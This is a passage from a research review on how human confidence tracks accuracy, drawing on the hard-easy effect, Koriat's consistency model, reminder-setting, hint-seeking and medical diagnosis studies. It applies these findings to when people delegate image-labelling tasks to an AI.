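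None of these studies reports how often people delegate hard items compared with very hard ones, so they neither confirm nor contradict the result that Fügener and colleagues found with photographs. The trivia and law-school data could show whether people are more doubtful about the hardest questions than about fairly hard ones, but only for people who see an AI's answer before giving their own. Spitzer and Holstein come closest for delegation, because people chose whether to delegate and rated themselves on each case. Making the comparison would also require knowing how accurate people are on each case when they work alone.

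## Research on confidence: why people misjudge hard items

For decades, psychologists have asked people how sure they are of their answers, mostly to quiz questions and without AI. This research helps show whether confidence tracks accuracy, which is the first requirement for selective delegation. Psychologists have found several reasons why confidence might stop tracking accuracy on hard items, and each predicts a different pattern of delegation.

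### The hard-easy effect

In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people are overconfident on hard quiz questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. As questions get harder, confidence falls, but more slowly than accuracy. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that, on questions with two possible answers, people were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75 percent right and underconfident when they got more right.

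In *Overconfidence*, Pulford and Colman (1997) sorted 60 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit into hard, medium and easy sets of 20, based on the answers of 57 students. They then gave one set to each of 150 other students, who had 30 seconds per question to write down an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 percent.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference, in points |
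|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 28.5% | 21.0% | +7.5 |
| Medium | 48.0% | 57.5% | −9.5 |
| Easy | 67.6% | 79.0% | −11.4 |

Accuracy fell by 21 points from the easy set to the medium set and by 37 points from the medium set to the hard set, but confidence fell by 20 points each time. So for each point of lost accuracy, confidence fell about half as much in the second step as in the first.

These students could still have delegated well despite their overconfidence. If they had been able to use an AI that was right 77 percent of the time, a typical student with 28.5 percent confidence would have correctly handed it a hard question. Overconfidence causes delegation mistakes only when it raises a person's confidence above the AI's accuracy.

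That happens more easily when people choose from a list of answers. The students had to recall their answers, and people notice when they can't think of one. People who pick from a list always end up with an answer and may feel sure of it. In the typical results that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise, answers that people are 90 percent sure of are right only about 75 percent of the time, and answers they call certain are wrong about 20 percent of the time. People who trust such a 90 percent rating will answer items themselves that an AI with 77 percent accuracy would get right slightly more often.

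People may lower their confidence as they go when every question is hard. In the hard set, Pulford and Colman found overconfidence of 13 to 18 points over the first ten questions and almost none over the last ten. Telling students the correct answer after each question made no detectable difference, so Pulford and Colman think the students noticed for themselves how badly they were doing. But Pulford and Colman don't mention varying the order of the questions, so the later ones may have been less misleading. They expected people to find this adjustment harder when easy and hard questions are mixed, as easy and hard photographs were in the image experiments.

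### What people go by when they judge an answer

Most researchers now think that people infer how likely they are to be right from cues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind, how familiar it feels and how much related information came with it. These cues usually accompany correct answers, but they can also accompany wrong ones. One older theory held instead that people sense directly how strong a memory is.

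Koriat (2008) tested one such cue, speed, in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*. He gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, deliberately including questions that people tend to get wrong. The students rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. Koriat then sorted the questions into 35 that a clear majority got right, 13 that a clear majority got wrong, and 57 with no clear majority.

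Students were more confident in their faster answers on all three kinds of question. On the questions most students got right, right answers came faster than wrong ones, so speed was a reasonable basis for confidence. On the questions most got wrong, the wrong answers came faster, so speed was misleading. The students seem to have relied on speed throughout, since they could not tell which kind of question they were facing.

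Koriat also describes an earlier experiment by Kelley and Lindsay, who showed people possible answers before asking the questions. Those answers then came to mind faster, and people were more confident in them. Something similar could happen with a sharp photograph of a malamute. The dog is easy to see, and the familiar word "husky" comes to mind at once. The viewer may take this ease as a sign that they know the breed, although the sharpness only makes it easy to see that there is a dog.

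### When most people choose the wrong answer

Koriat's theory explains why people who are wrong can be more confident than people who are right. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012), he proposes that people call to mind several considerations, choose the answer that most of them favour, and feel more confident the more those considerations agree. People draw on much the same considerations for a given question, so those who choose the most popular answer are also the most confident, even when that answer is wrong.

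Suppose the photograph shows a malamute, and people are deciding between "malamute" and "husky". Three features of the dog come to mind, and each has a 70 percent chance of suggesting a husky. People choose the breed that at least two features suggest, and their confidence is the share of features that agree with their choice. Then 78 percent of people choose "husky", with an average confidence of 81 percent. The other 22 percent correctly choose "malamute", with an average confidence of 71 percent.

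If each feature instead had a 70 percent chance of suggesting a malamute, 78 percent of people would be right. Average confidence across everyone would be 79 percent in both cases. It would be lowest, at 75 percent, if each feature were equally likely to suggest either breed.

*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports an experiment that fits this prediction. Koriat gave 120 students two-choice questions from five tasks, including general knowledge, geography and judging which of two lines was longer. He analyzed 62 items that most students got right and 62 that most got wrong, matched so that the majorities were about the same size.

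| Items | Correct answers | Average confidence | Confidence of those who were right | Confidence of those who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 68.6% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 64.9% |
| Most people wrong | 31.0% | 69.8% | 66.6% | 70.8% |

The students were as confident on the items most of them got wrong as on those most of them got right. Confidence was lowest on items that about half the students got right, and rose as items got easier or harder. On the items most students got wrong, those who answered correctly were less confident than those who answered incorrectly.

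Koriat also calculated resolution with the measure Li and Steyvers use, on which 0.5 means confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Resolution was 0.60 for the items most students got right, 0.43 for those most got wrong, and 0.52 for both sets combined. Someone with a resolution of 0.52 gains almost nothing by using confidence to choose which items to delegate. In another of Koriat's studies, which used a random sample of items, resolution was 0.67.

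The effect also appears in tasks that don't involve trick questions about facts. Koriat compiled results from 16 experiments on subjects such as memory for sentences, geography and predicting other people's preferences. In all of them, people who were right were more confident on the items that people usually get right, and people who were wrong were more confident on the deceptive ones. In two of the experiments, from Koriat (2011), people compared the lengths of irregular lines and the areas of shapes. These are the closest to labelling photographs, because people judged what they saw instead of recalling facts.

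Koriat chose the items in his main experiment so that half would mislead people. He argues that such items are uncommon in everyday life, where most of what people believe about ordinary matters is true, so confidence is usually a good guide to accuracy. How far this applies to delegation depends on the items people face. An organization that sends routine cases to software and leaves the unusual ones to people may be giving them more misleading items than they would otherwise see.

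### When there is little evidence either way

Confidence can also stop tracking accuracy on items that do not mislead anyone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model decisions from noisy evidence, shows why. Suppose a person looks at a photograph of a dog and forms an impression that can be expressed as a number, positive if the dog seems to be a malamute and negative if it seems to be a husky. When the dog is a malamute, this number equals the real evidence in the picture plus random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The person chooses the label that matches the number's sign and is more confident the further the number is from zero.

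The table gives the average distance from zero for four photographs with different amounts of real evidence. The last column is based on the assumption that people delegate whenever the distance is below 0.25, a threshold chosen to give a delegation rate of about 20 percent on the hardest photograph.

| Real evidence | People who are right | Distance when right | Distance when wrong | Distance for everyone | Delegation rate |
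|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 | 2.02 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 1.17 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 20% |

As the evidence gets weaker, right and wrong answers feel more alike. On the easiest photograph, the impressions that lead to right answers are more than five times as strong as those that lead to wrong ones. On the hardest photograph, the two are almost equally strong because both are mostly noise.

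Average confidence also levels off, falling steeply between the first two photographs but hardly at all between the last two, because noise alone produces an average distance of 0.80. The delegation rate levels off for the same reason. It rises by 9 percentage points as accuracy drops from 98 to 84 percent, but by only 3 as accuracy drops from 69 to 54 percent. Delegation followed a similar curve in the image experiments, where people chose among ten labels.

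This calculation assumes that people treat an impression of a given strength the same way in every photograph. Someone who knew that a photograph contained almost no evidence would discount a strong impression of it. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, lists failing to adjust enough in this way as one of the proposed explanations of the hard-easy effect. In a mixed set of photographs, people would have to judge how much evidence each one contains from little more than the impression itself.

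### Puzzling photographs and misleading ones

The weakness of people's evidence explains why delegation levels off, but this simple model predicts that people delegate equally difficult photographs at equal rates. The actual rates varied much more than chance allows. Part of the reason may be that some hard photographs are puzzling, so people know they are guessing, while others are misleading, so people confidently choose a wrong label.

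In Koriat's 2008 study, students were right 53 percent of the time and 65 percent confident on the 57 questions without a clear majority answer. On the 13 questions that most students got wrong, they were right 23 percent of the time and 69 percent confident. Students who delegated when unsure would therefore have handed over the questions without a clear majority more often, even though they did much worse on the other 13.

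With puzzling photographs, delegation should rise with difficulty, because people who are closer to guessing have more doubts. With misleading photographs, it should fall. The fewer people get the photograph right, the more of them agree on the tempting wrong label, and the surer they are. The rates in this example are invented:

| People who are right | Delegate a puzzling photograph | Delegate a misleading one | Average of the two |
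|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| 40% | 26% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 32% | 4% | 18% |

In a set with equal numbers of puzzling and misleading photographs, the line relating delegation to difficulty is flat, because two strong but opposite relationships cancel out in the average. The individual photographs lie about 9 points above or below the line, which is close to the scatter in the first image experiment. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, so they show only that a mixture could explain the data. Delegation would rise with difficulty if the set had more puzzling photographs than misleading ones, and fall if it had fewer.

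The gap between the two kinds in the mixture grows from 4 points to 28 as the photographs get harder, so delegation rates should vary most among the photographs that the fewest people get right. Researchers could check this prediction.

Researchers could also sort the hard photographs by which wrong labels people chose. If 20 percent of people correctly choose "malamute" and the rest spread evenly over the other nine labels, each wrong label gets about 9 percent. The right answer is then the most popular one, and the photograph is puzzling. If 20 percent choose "malamute" but 60 percent choose "husky", the photograph is misleading. Both photographs would appear at the same point on a chart of difficulty, because 20 percent of people get each one right. With only two possible answers, any item that clearly fewer than half of people get right must be misleading, which is why Koriat could identify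 such items from accuracy alone.

Telling people to delegate when they are unsure will send more of the puzzling photographs to the AI, but it will do little for the misleading ones, because most people have no doubts about them. Those who do have doubts are often people who answered correctly. In Koriat's 2018 experiment, the students who resisted the tempting answer were about 4 points less confident than those who chose it, so they would have been somewhat more likely to delegate an item they had right.

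An expert may be an exception to this. Koriat's theory assumes that people draw on the same considerations, but a breeder who has kept malamutes for years has others to draw on. She can confidently give the right answer to an item that most people confidently get wrong.

### How much of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artefact

Some psychologists doubt that the hard-easy effect reveals much about how people think. Juslin and colleagues argue that most of it would appear even if people judged their own knowledge without bias.

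One source of the hard-easy effect is the rating scale. If people rate their confidence from 50 to 100 percent, someone who gets every question right can only err toward underconfidence, and someone who gets half of them right can only err toward overconfidence. Any carelessness in using the scale will therefore look like a hard-easy effect.

Luck can also produce the hard-easy effect. Suppose someone has a 75 percent chance of getting each question right and always reports 75 percent confidence. On tests of 20 questions, their score will typically vary by about 10 percentage points either way. If they score 65 percent, the test looks hard and they look overconfident, while a score of 85 percent makes the test look easy and makes them look underconfident. Merkle proves that even people whose confidence is perfectly accurate on every question will show a hard-easy effect across tests in almost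 all realistic situations.

Random error in the ratings has a similar effect, which Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) analysed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*. When a person rates a set of answers at 95 percent, some get that rating because of an upward error, so fewer than 95 percent of the set will be right and the person looks overconfident. If researchers instead select the questions that the person has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly, the errors mostly lower the ratings, and the same person looks underconfident.

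The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people learn which cues work in their surroundings, and look overconfident when researchers pick questions on which those cues fail. In one of their experiments, people got 53 percent of informally chosen questions right and were strongly overconfident. With randomly chosen questions, they got 72 percent right and the overconfidence disappeared.

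Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 sets of results from two-choice general-knowledge tests to see how much these problems explain:

| Questions | Sets of results | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by researchers | 95 | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| Random samples | 35 | 73% | 72% | 1 |

On tests where people answered 65 percent of the questions correctly, overconfidence was 10 points for chosen questions and 5 for random ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the difference. With random questions, overconfidence still rose by about 5 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy. But when Juslin and colleagues corrected data from their own laboratory for luck and the limits of the confidence scale, the increase in those data shrank from about 6 points to 2 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

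Other researchers were not persuaded. Keren, whom Juslin and colleagues quote, argued that enough studies had found overconfidence with carefully randomised questions to rule out a purely statistical explanation. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, objected that some of the critics seemed to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

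The critics' case is strong for the studies they reviewed but weaker for some other evidence. Pulford and Colman used a separate group's answers to sort their questions by difficulty, so luck in the main experiment could not have determined which questions counted as hard. The ends of the scale might explain some of the overconfidence on hard questions, where accuracy was 21 percent, but not the underconfidence on medium questions, where accuracy was near the middle of the scale.

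Koriat's reversals are even harder to explain as noise. Random error in ratings makes people's confidence in right and wrong answers more similar, but it does not make them consistently more confident when they are wrong. Koriat accepts that people are well calibrated on representative questions, but argues that choosing such questions also makes people seem better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they really are, because it leaves out most of the items that mislead them.

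These artefacts do not explain the flat line for hard photographs either. In the first image experiment, the researchers measured difficulty and delegation in different groups of people, so chance errors could not link the two. Error in measuring difficulty flattens a line, but with about 150 people labelling each photograph, it would have reduced the slope by only about a tenth.

### People who overrate themselves

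Some people misjudge themselves more than others. Kruger and Dunning reported in 1999 that people who do badly on tests of logic, grammar and humour greatly overestimate how well they do compared with others. They suggested that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one. If this is right, the people who would gain most from delegating tasks to AI may be the least likely to do it.

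The argument about luck applies to people as well as to tests. Someone who has a bad day scores low and looks overconfident, even if they know their usual ability exactly. Koriat's 2008 data show how much this can matter. He split his students into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half:

| Students | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring half | 63.4% | 71.9% | 8.5 |
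| Lower-scoring half | 52.8% | 67.6% | 14.8 |

The lower-scoring half of students was more overconfident by about 6 points. But the split into halves and the measure of overconfidence both came from the same 105 answers, and a rough calculation from the published averages shows that luck would produce 4 or 5 of those points. There may be a real difference, but it is probably much smaller than 6 points. The reversal on misleading questions was about as strong in the higher-scoring half, so knowing more did not protect students from it.

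People who score lower are not always more overconfident. In Pulford and Colman's experiment, women got 49 percent of the questions right and men 59 percent, yet the women underestimated themselves by 6 points and the men by less than 1. Pulford and Colman suggest that social pressure to appear modest may be part of the reason.

Overestimating their own competence also affects how people use AI. In a 2023 study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, those who did so tended to rely too little on the AI and to reject recommendations they should have accepted, as Koch (2026) reports in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. The participants received advice, so the result may not apply exactly to delegation. But someone who rejects an AI's answer after seeing it seems unlikely to delegate the item without seeing the answer.

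Koch argues that AI does more than exaggerate the pattern Kruger and Dunning described. People may judge their ability by the quality of what they produce with AI, even when their understanding has not improved. This would fit Fernandes and colleagues' finding that people using ChatGPT overestimated their scores whether they did well or badly.

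## Asking for help without AI: reminders, hints and consultations

Misplaced confidence leads to poor delegation only if people act on it. The image experiments suggest that they do, but people may also keep a photograph rather than delegate it because they dislike or distrust the AI. Psychologists have studied similar choices in which attitudes to AI play no part, such as whether to set a reminder, pay for a hint, decline to answer a question or order another medical test.

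### Setting reminders

Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, introduced a computer task in which participants drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in numerical order. Before each round, they learn that certain circles must go to a different edge. They can memorise this, or they can start by moving those circles next to the edge where they belong, so that each circle's position serves as a reminder when its turn comes.

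Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, gave 363 people a version of the task with three special circles per round. The software blocked reminders for the first ten rounds so the researchers could measure each person's unaided ability. People also predicted what share of the special circles they would get right. In the next ten rounds they could set reminders, and the researchers told 188 people how and left the other 175 to discover it.

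People got 83 percent of the special circles right from memory. Those who knew about reminders from the start used them for about 53 percent of the special circles, and the others used them for about 39 percent. The table shows how many standard deviations reminder-setting changes when confidence or unaided accuracy rises by one standard deviation while the other stays the same.

| Group | Confidence | Unaided accuracy |
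|---|---|---|
| Told about reminders | −0.21 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Not told | −0.38 | −0.18 |

In both groups, less confident people set more reminders than more confident people of equal ability. But a test with thirty circles measures ability only roughly, with a typical error of about 7 percentage points for someone who gets 83 percent right. Confidence might therefore reflect some real differences in memory that the test missed.

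Two other results make that explanation unlikely to be the whole story. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, describe a 2015 experiment in which confidence had no correlation with accuracy (−0.01) and still predicted who set reminders. In a later experiment, the researchers described the same practice results to some people as excellent work and to others as leaving room for improvement. Praise made people more confident without improving their memory, and the more confident they became, the less they relied on reminders. (Researchers have also tried to correct people's confidence by training, as Engeler and Gilbert (2020) did in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*.)

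These findings are mostly about which people set reminders, not which items they set them for. Boldt and Gilbert found that most participants used reminders either almost always or hardly ever.

### Confidence from an unrelated task

Gilbert also measured confidence in two visual tasks unrelated to remembering circles. People judged which of two grids had more filled squares or stronger contrast, and the software adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 70 percent of the time. Those who were less confident about the grids set more reminders in the circle task. The correlation was weak, at −0.13, compared with −0.21 for confidence in the circle task.

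This seems to show that a general lack of confidence leads people to seek help they don't need. But when Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, tested the idea again with 138 people, those who were less confident about the grids again set more reminders and also remembered the circles less well, so they needed more reminders (visual confidence and memory accuracy correlated at 0.26). Once the researchers compared people's choices with the best choice for someone with their memory, the link with visual confidence was no longer significant, though the link with confidence in the memory task remained.

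Sachdeva and Gilbert offered people 10 points for each special circle they placed correctly from memory and between 1 and 9 points for each one they placed with reminders, which let the researchers define the best choice. People got 62 percent right from memory and 99 percent right with reminders. On those averages, they should have chosen reminders only when the offer was above 6.3 points, but they switched to reminders at about 3.9.

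Underconfidence may explain much of this overuse. Before the task, people expected to get only 44 percent right from memory, which would make 4.5 the right switching point. Asked again afterwards, they said 59 percent, which would make it 6.0. How much of the overuse comes from underconfidence therefore depends on which estimate they acted on. Kirk, Robinson and Gilbert (2020), in *Trait anxiety does not correlate with metacognitive confidence or reminder usage*, found the same overuse among 300 people, and it again correlated with how people judged their own memory.

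Whether people set reminders depends on more than their confidence. Gilbert and colleagues report that people still set too many reminders after easy practice and praise had made them overconfident. Paying people for performance reduced the excess, which suggests that they set reminders partly to save mental effort. People also tended to stick with whichever method the researchers had previously made them use.

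*Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, an experiment in which people had to act after a delay, is a partial exception. Longer delays lowered people's confidence and increased their use of reminders, but less confident people did not set significantly more reminders than others (the correlation was −0.08). The experiment had only 52 participants, so the true correlation could easily be as strong as the ones Gilbert found.

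Children sometimes notice a difficulty without acting on it. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, children under nine knew they were more likely to forget three things than one, but they set reminders equally often for both. Children over eleven set more reminders when they had more to remember, as adults do.

### Paying for a hint

Experiments with hints come closer to selective delegation, because people decide separately about each item. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) ran four experiments in which a total of 134 people learned pairs of words. Half the pairs were easy, because the words were related, and half were difficult. In the first three experiments, people could save up to half the pairs to the computer. In the first experiment, they saved 75 percent of the difficult pairs and 15 percent of the easy ones.

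During the test, people saw one word of a pair and had to type the other. They had to rely on memory on half the trials and could ask for help on the rest. Help showed them the first two letters of the answer if they had saved the pair. They earned 20 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 3 each time they asked for help.

Let *P* be the chance of recalling the word unaided and *H* the amount by which a hint raises that chance. Then:

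Expected points without a hint: 20*P* − 20(1 − *P*) = 40*P* − 20

Expected points with a hint: 40(*P* + *H*) − 20 − 3

The difference is 40*H* − 3, so a person should ask whenever they expect a hint to raise their chance by more than 7.5 percentage points. Hu and colleagues compared three versions of this model, in which people believe that hints help equally at every level of memory, more when memory is strong, or more when it is weak. The last version fitted best. In this version, people ask for help when their chance of recalling the word falls below a threshold.

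In the three experiments that collected confidence ratings, people were less confident about the words they asked for help with. People with lower average confidence also asked more often, even after the researchers controlled for how well each person remembered the words (the correlations between confidence and asking were −0.66, −0.51 and −0.43).

The model also gives an estimate of the threshold and of how much hints really helped:

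| Experiment | Ask below this chance of recall (easy / difficult) | Hint adds, in points (easy / difficult) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% / 43% | 65 / 16 |
| 2a | 65% / 42% | 22 / 22 |
| 2b | 70% / 52% | 63 / 29 |
| 3 | 62% / 62% | 50 / 20 |

In three of the four experiments, people's chance of recall had to be lower for difficult pairs than for easy ones before they asked for help. Hu and colleagues suggest that people expected hints to be more useful for related words, which was usually true. But their model assumes that people know their own chance of recall exactly. If people overestimate themselves on difficult pairs, as the hard-easy effect would predict, they may think they have a 61 percent chance of recalling a pair when the real chance is 43 percent. They would then seem to apply a stricter threshold to difficult pairs even though they used the same one for all pairs. The choices alone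 are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

People also seem to have asked too rarely. In the last experiment the computer had saved every pair, so a hint was always available. A hint added at least 20 points on average, far above the 7.5 needed to make asking worthwhile. If hints helped that much with half-remembered words too, people should have asked for one whenever their chance of recalling the word was below about 92 percent, but their actual threshold was 62 percent.

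### Declining to answer

Someone who is unsure can also say "I don't know". In Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith's 1996 account of this choice, a person thinks of a best answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that confidence passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the stakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, it is worth answering only above 50 percent confidence. If a wrong answer loses four points instead, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

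Withholding answers improves accuracy only if people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose someone has answers to 100 questions, 60 of them right, and withholds the 40 they are least sure of. The last column shows the result if they instead delegated those 40 to an AI that is right 77 percent of the time.

| Right answers among the 40 | Accuracy of the 60 answers given | Right answers out of 100 with delegation |
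|---|---|---|
| 24 (no resolution) | 60% | 66.8 |
| 12 | 80% | 78.8 |
| 0 (perfect resolution) | 100% | 90.8 |

People who lack resolution, the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, don't become more accurate by withholding answers, however high the threshold, and they give fewer right answers. Delegating to a more accurate AI still raises their scores. Improved accuracy from withholding is therefore good evidence of self-knowledge, but an improved score from delegation may be only weak evidence.

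In most studies of adults, the correlation within each person between low confidence and withholding an answer is almost perfect. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, finds that the confidence level below which people opt out is stable across tasks and incentives, whether the option is "don't know", "skip" or "help", although how often they opt out varies. If the same is true of delegation, people may not sufficiently raise the confidence level below which they delegate when a better AI becomes available.

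### Answering, withholding or asking

People follow their confidence less closely when they ask for help than when they withhold an answer. In four experiments with 545 people, participants answered general-knowledge questions with a range of numbers, such as a span of years, and rated their confidence. Depending on the group, they could then withhold the answer, ask for help, do either or do neither. The correlation between confidence and asking for help was between about −0.15 and −0.70, where −1 means that people always ask about the answers they are less sure of. The correlation was consistently stronger for withholding.

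The scoring partly explains this. A right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, withholding an answer scored 0, and asking for help deducted 1. If *p* is the chance of being right unaided and *h* the chance after help, answering unaided scores an average of 4*p* − 2 points and asking for help scores an average of 4*h* − 3. Asking therefore beats withholding only if *h* is above 75 percent.

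In the first three experiments, help consisted of four possible answers to choose from. Someone with no idea would still have only a 25 percent chance of choosing correctly, so they should withhold their answer. Help was worth buying only for people who knew enough to recognise the right answer. People who could withhold, ask for help or answer unaided behaved roughly this way. They were least confident when they withheld, more confident when they asked for help, and most confident when they answered.

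However, the difference between asking and withholding remained in the last experiment, where help was an answer from a previous participant who had done better than 80 percent of others. Such an answer could help even someone with no idea, so other motives probably matter too, such as curiosity, reluctance to spend more time or a wish to manage alone. The option to withhold an answer made the answers people gave more accurate in all three experiments that tested this, but the option to ask for help clearly did so in only one.

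People who are confident in wrong answers can miss out on help they need, even if they decide sensibly when to ask for it. *Metacognitive monitoring and help-seeking decisions on mathematical equivalence problems* reports on 52 children aged about 7 to 10 who were very confident even when their answers were wrong. Their decisions about asking for help were largely strategic, given how sure they felt.

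### Doctors and difficult cases

In 2013, Meyer and colleagues tested whether doctors seek more help when they are more likely to be wrong. They gave 118 US general internists four written cases in stages, from the patient's history to definitive test results. After each stage, the doctors gave possible diagnoses and rated their confidence.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence, out of 10 |
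|---|---|---|
| Two easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Two harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

On the harder cases, doctors' accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, while their confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. Before showing the doctors the definitive results, the researchers asked which further resources they would want. More confident doctors requested fewer diagnostic tests. Doctors requested more reference materials for the harder cases, but *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations. Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) quotes the researchers' concern that doctors may fail to request extra resources when they most need them.

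The doctors noticed some difference between the cases, since they wanted to look more things up for the harder ones. But there were only two harder cases, and almost everyone got them wrong, so the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy may depend a lot on which cases were chosen.

Other medical studies find weaker versions of the same problem. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents in internal medicine wanted additional resources for 68 percent of the cases they got wrong and 59 percent of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. They did judge the cases they got wrong to be more complex. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, the share of participants who were right ranged from 35 to 70 percent across seven cases, while average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2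 out of 10. Confidence was slightly higher on the case that 35 percent got right than on one that 54 percent got right.

Suppose the internists could have delegated the harder cases to an AI that diagnoses half of them correctly. If 6.4 out of 10 means a 64 percent chance of being right, a typical doctor who compared that with the AI's 50 percent would keep the case. The doctor would be following the delegation rule, but the diagnosis would almost always be wrong.

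### How far this applies to AI

Someone deciding whether to set a reminder hardly needs to consider whether it will work. Reminders raised accuracy to 99 percent in Sachdeva and Gilbert's task, so anyone who doubted their memory could be sure that a reminder would help. An AI, however, may fail on the same items as the person. The hints were more like help from an AI because they usually added less on the difficult pairs, but they were still based on correct information.

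People who take a hint or order a test still give the final answer themselves. These experiments therefore can't show whether people who doubt themselves would let an AI answer for them without seeing its answer.

People set too many reminders but delegated too few photographs to AI. Confidence could explain both mistakes, since people underestimated their memory for the circles and overestimated how many photographs they had labelled correctly. A wish to avoid effort could explain only the overuse of reminders, since delegating photographs also saves effort and the same wish would have led people to delegate more of them.

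## Experiments that try to improve delegation

Explaining a good rule for delegating to people in the image experiments made them delegate more but hardly improved their accuracy, and no such rule can help with photographs that people wrongly feel sure of. Researchers have also tried to make people's doubts more accurate by telling them how well they are doing, training them to predict their own scores, or showing them how the AI works. They have also tried telling people where the AI fails and letting the AI decide who answers.

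### Telling people whether they were right

The simplest remedy is feedback. In the 604-person experiment, Fügener and colleagues showed about half of the participants the correct label after each of the first 50 photographs. Among participants who could delegate afterwards, those who had received feedback delegated 20 percent of the photographs, compared with 19 percent for the others. Accuracy was 77.1 percent with feedback and 76.5 percent without, and the margin of error allows for a benefit of at most about 3 percentage points.

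These participants never saw the AI's answers during the feedback, so they could not learn how their performance compared with the AI's. In the February 2021 experiment, all 289 participants could delegate from the start, and 141 of them saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. Fügener and colleagues did not predict whether this feedback would increase or reduce delegation. Seeing the AI do better might encourage people to use it, but earlier research had found that people lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes.

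Feedback had almost no effect on delegation or accuracy. People delegated 12.0 percent of the photographs without feedback and 12.4 percent with it, and their accuracy was 53.4 percent without it and 54.4 percent with it.

People delegated surprisingly little. After 50 photographs, a typical participant with feedback would have seen that the AI had labeled about 38 correctly and that they had labeled about 27 correctly themselves. Someone who knew only this, and not which of their own labels were wrong, should have delegated every photograph from then on. But half the group delegated at most one photograph out of 100.

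This happened either because people paid little attention to the feedback or because they preferred to answer for themselves, not because they were poor at knowing which photographs they could label. Inattention is plausible, since a quarter of this group scored 34 percent or less on a task where guessing gives 10 percent.

Feedback also did not help people tell which photographs they were likely to get wrong. On hard photographs, their certainty still did not track their accuracy. On easy ones, certainty rose slightly less steeply with accuracy when people received feedback (a slope of 1.37) than when they did not (1.53). This may be because feedback on one photograph has little bearing on the next. A person who mislabels a malamute learns that they are weak on dog breeds, which is useful only if more dogs follow. Over many photographs, people mostly learn their overall accuracy from feedback,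 which could correct their calibration but not their resolution.

### Practising predictions

Feedback may work better when people first commit to a prediction. Ngai and Gilbert tested this in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), using the circle task, in which people either remember where special circles go or set reminders. Half of the 164 participants did five practice rounds in which they predicted what share of the circles they would get right from memory and then learned their actual score. The other half practised without predictions or scores. In the main task, everyone chose between earning 10 points per correct circle from memory and earning fewer points with reminders.

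| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the main task | 47% | 59% |
| Accuracy from memory | 65% | 70% |
| Offer at which people switched to reminders | 5.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Best offer at which to switch | 6.7 points | 7.1 points |

Both groups underestimated their memory and set too many reminders. Training reduced the underestimate from 18 to 11 percentage points and halved the distance between the actual and best switching points, from 1.6 to 0.8.

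A second experiment, with 416 people in four groups, separated the parts of the training. The table shows how far people were from the right value on average, whether too high or too low:

| Practice | Confidence off by | Switching point off by |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions or scores | 25 points | 2.4 |
| Predictions only | 28 points | 2.3 |
| Predictions and scores | 18 points | 1.9 |
| Predictions, scores and a statement of over- or underestimation | 19 points | 2.0 |

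People improved when they predicted their scores and then learned their actual scores, but not when they only made predictions. Telling them explicitly whether they had guessed too high or too low led to no further improvement.

This result is weaker than it looks, because Ngai and Gilbert had planned to test whether training reduced the average tendency to set too many reminders, and in the second experiment it did not. The fully trained group showed this tendency slightly more than the untrained group. The improvement appears only when setting too many and too few reminders count equally as errors. That measure is sensible for training that should make some people more confident and others less, but Ngai and Gilbert had not committed to it in advance.

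An earlier version of this training, by Engeler and Gilbert, also made people's confidence more accurate but did not change their use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert paid a bonus to the top-scoring half of participants and used a more sensitive task, and either change could explain why they found an effect. More accurate confidence may improve people's choices only when they have a reason to care about their score.

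Spitzer and Holstein report that Ma and colleagues (2024) showed people how far their past confidence had differed from their past accuracy, and that people then relied on AI more appropriately.

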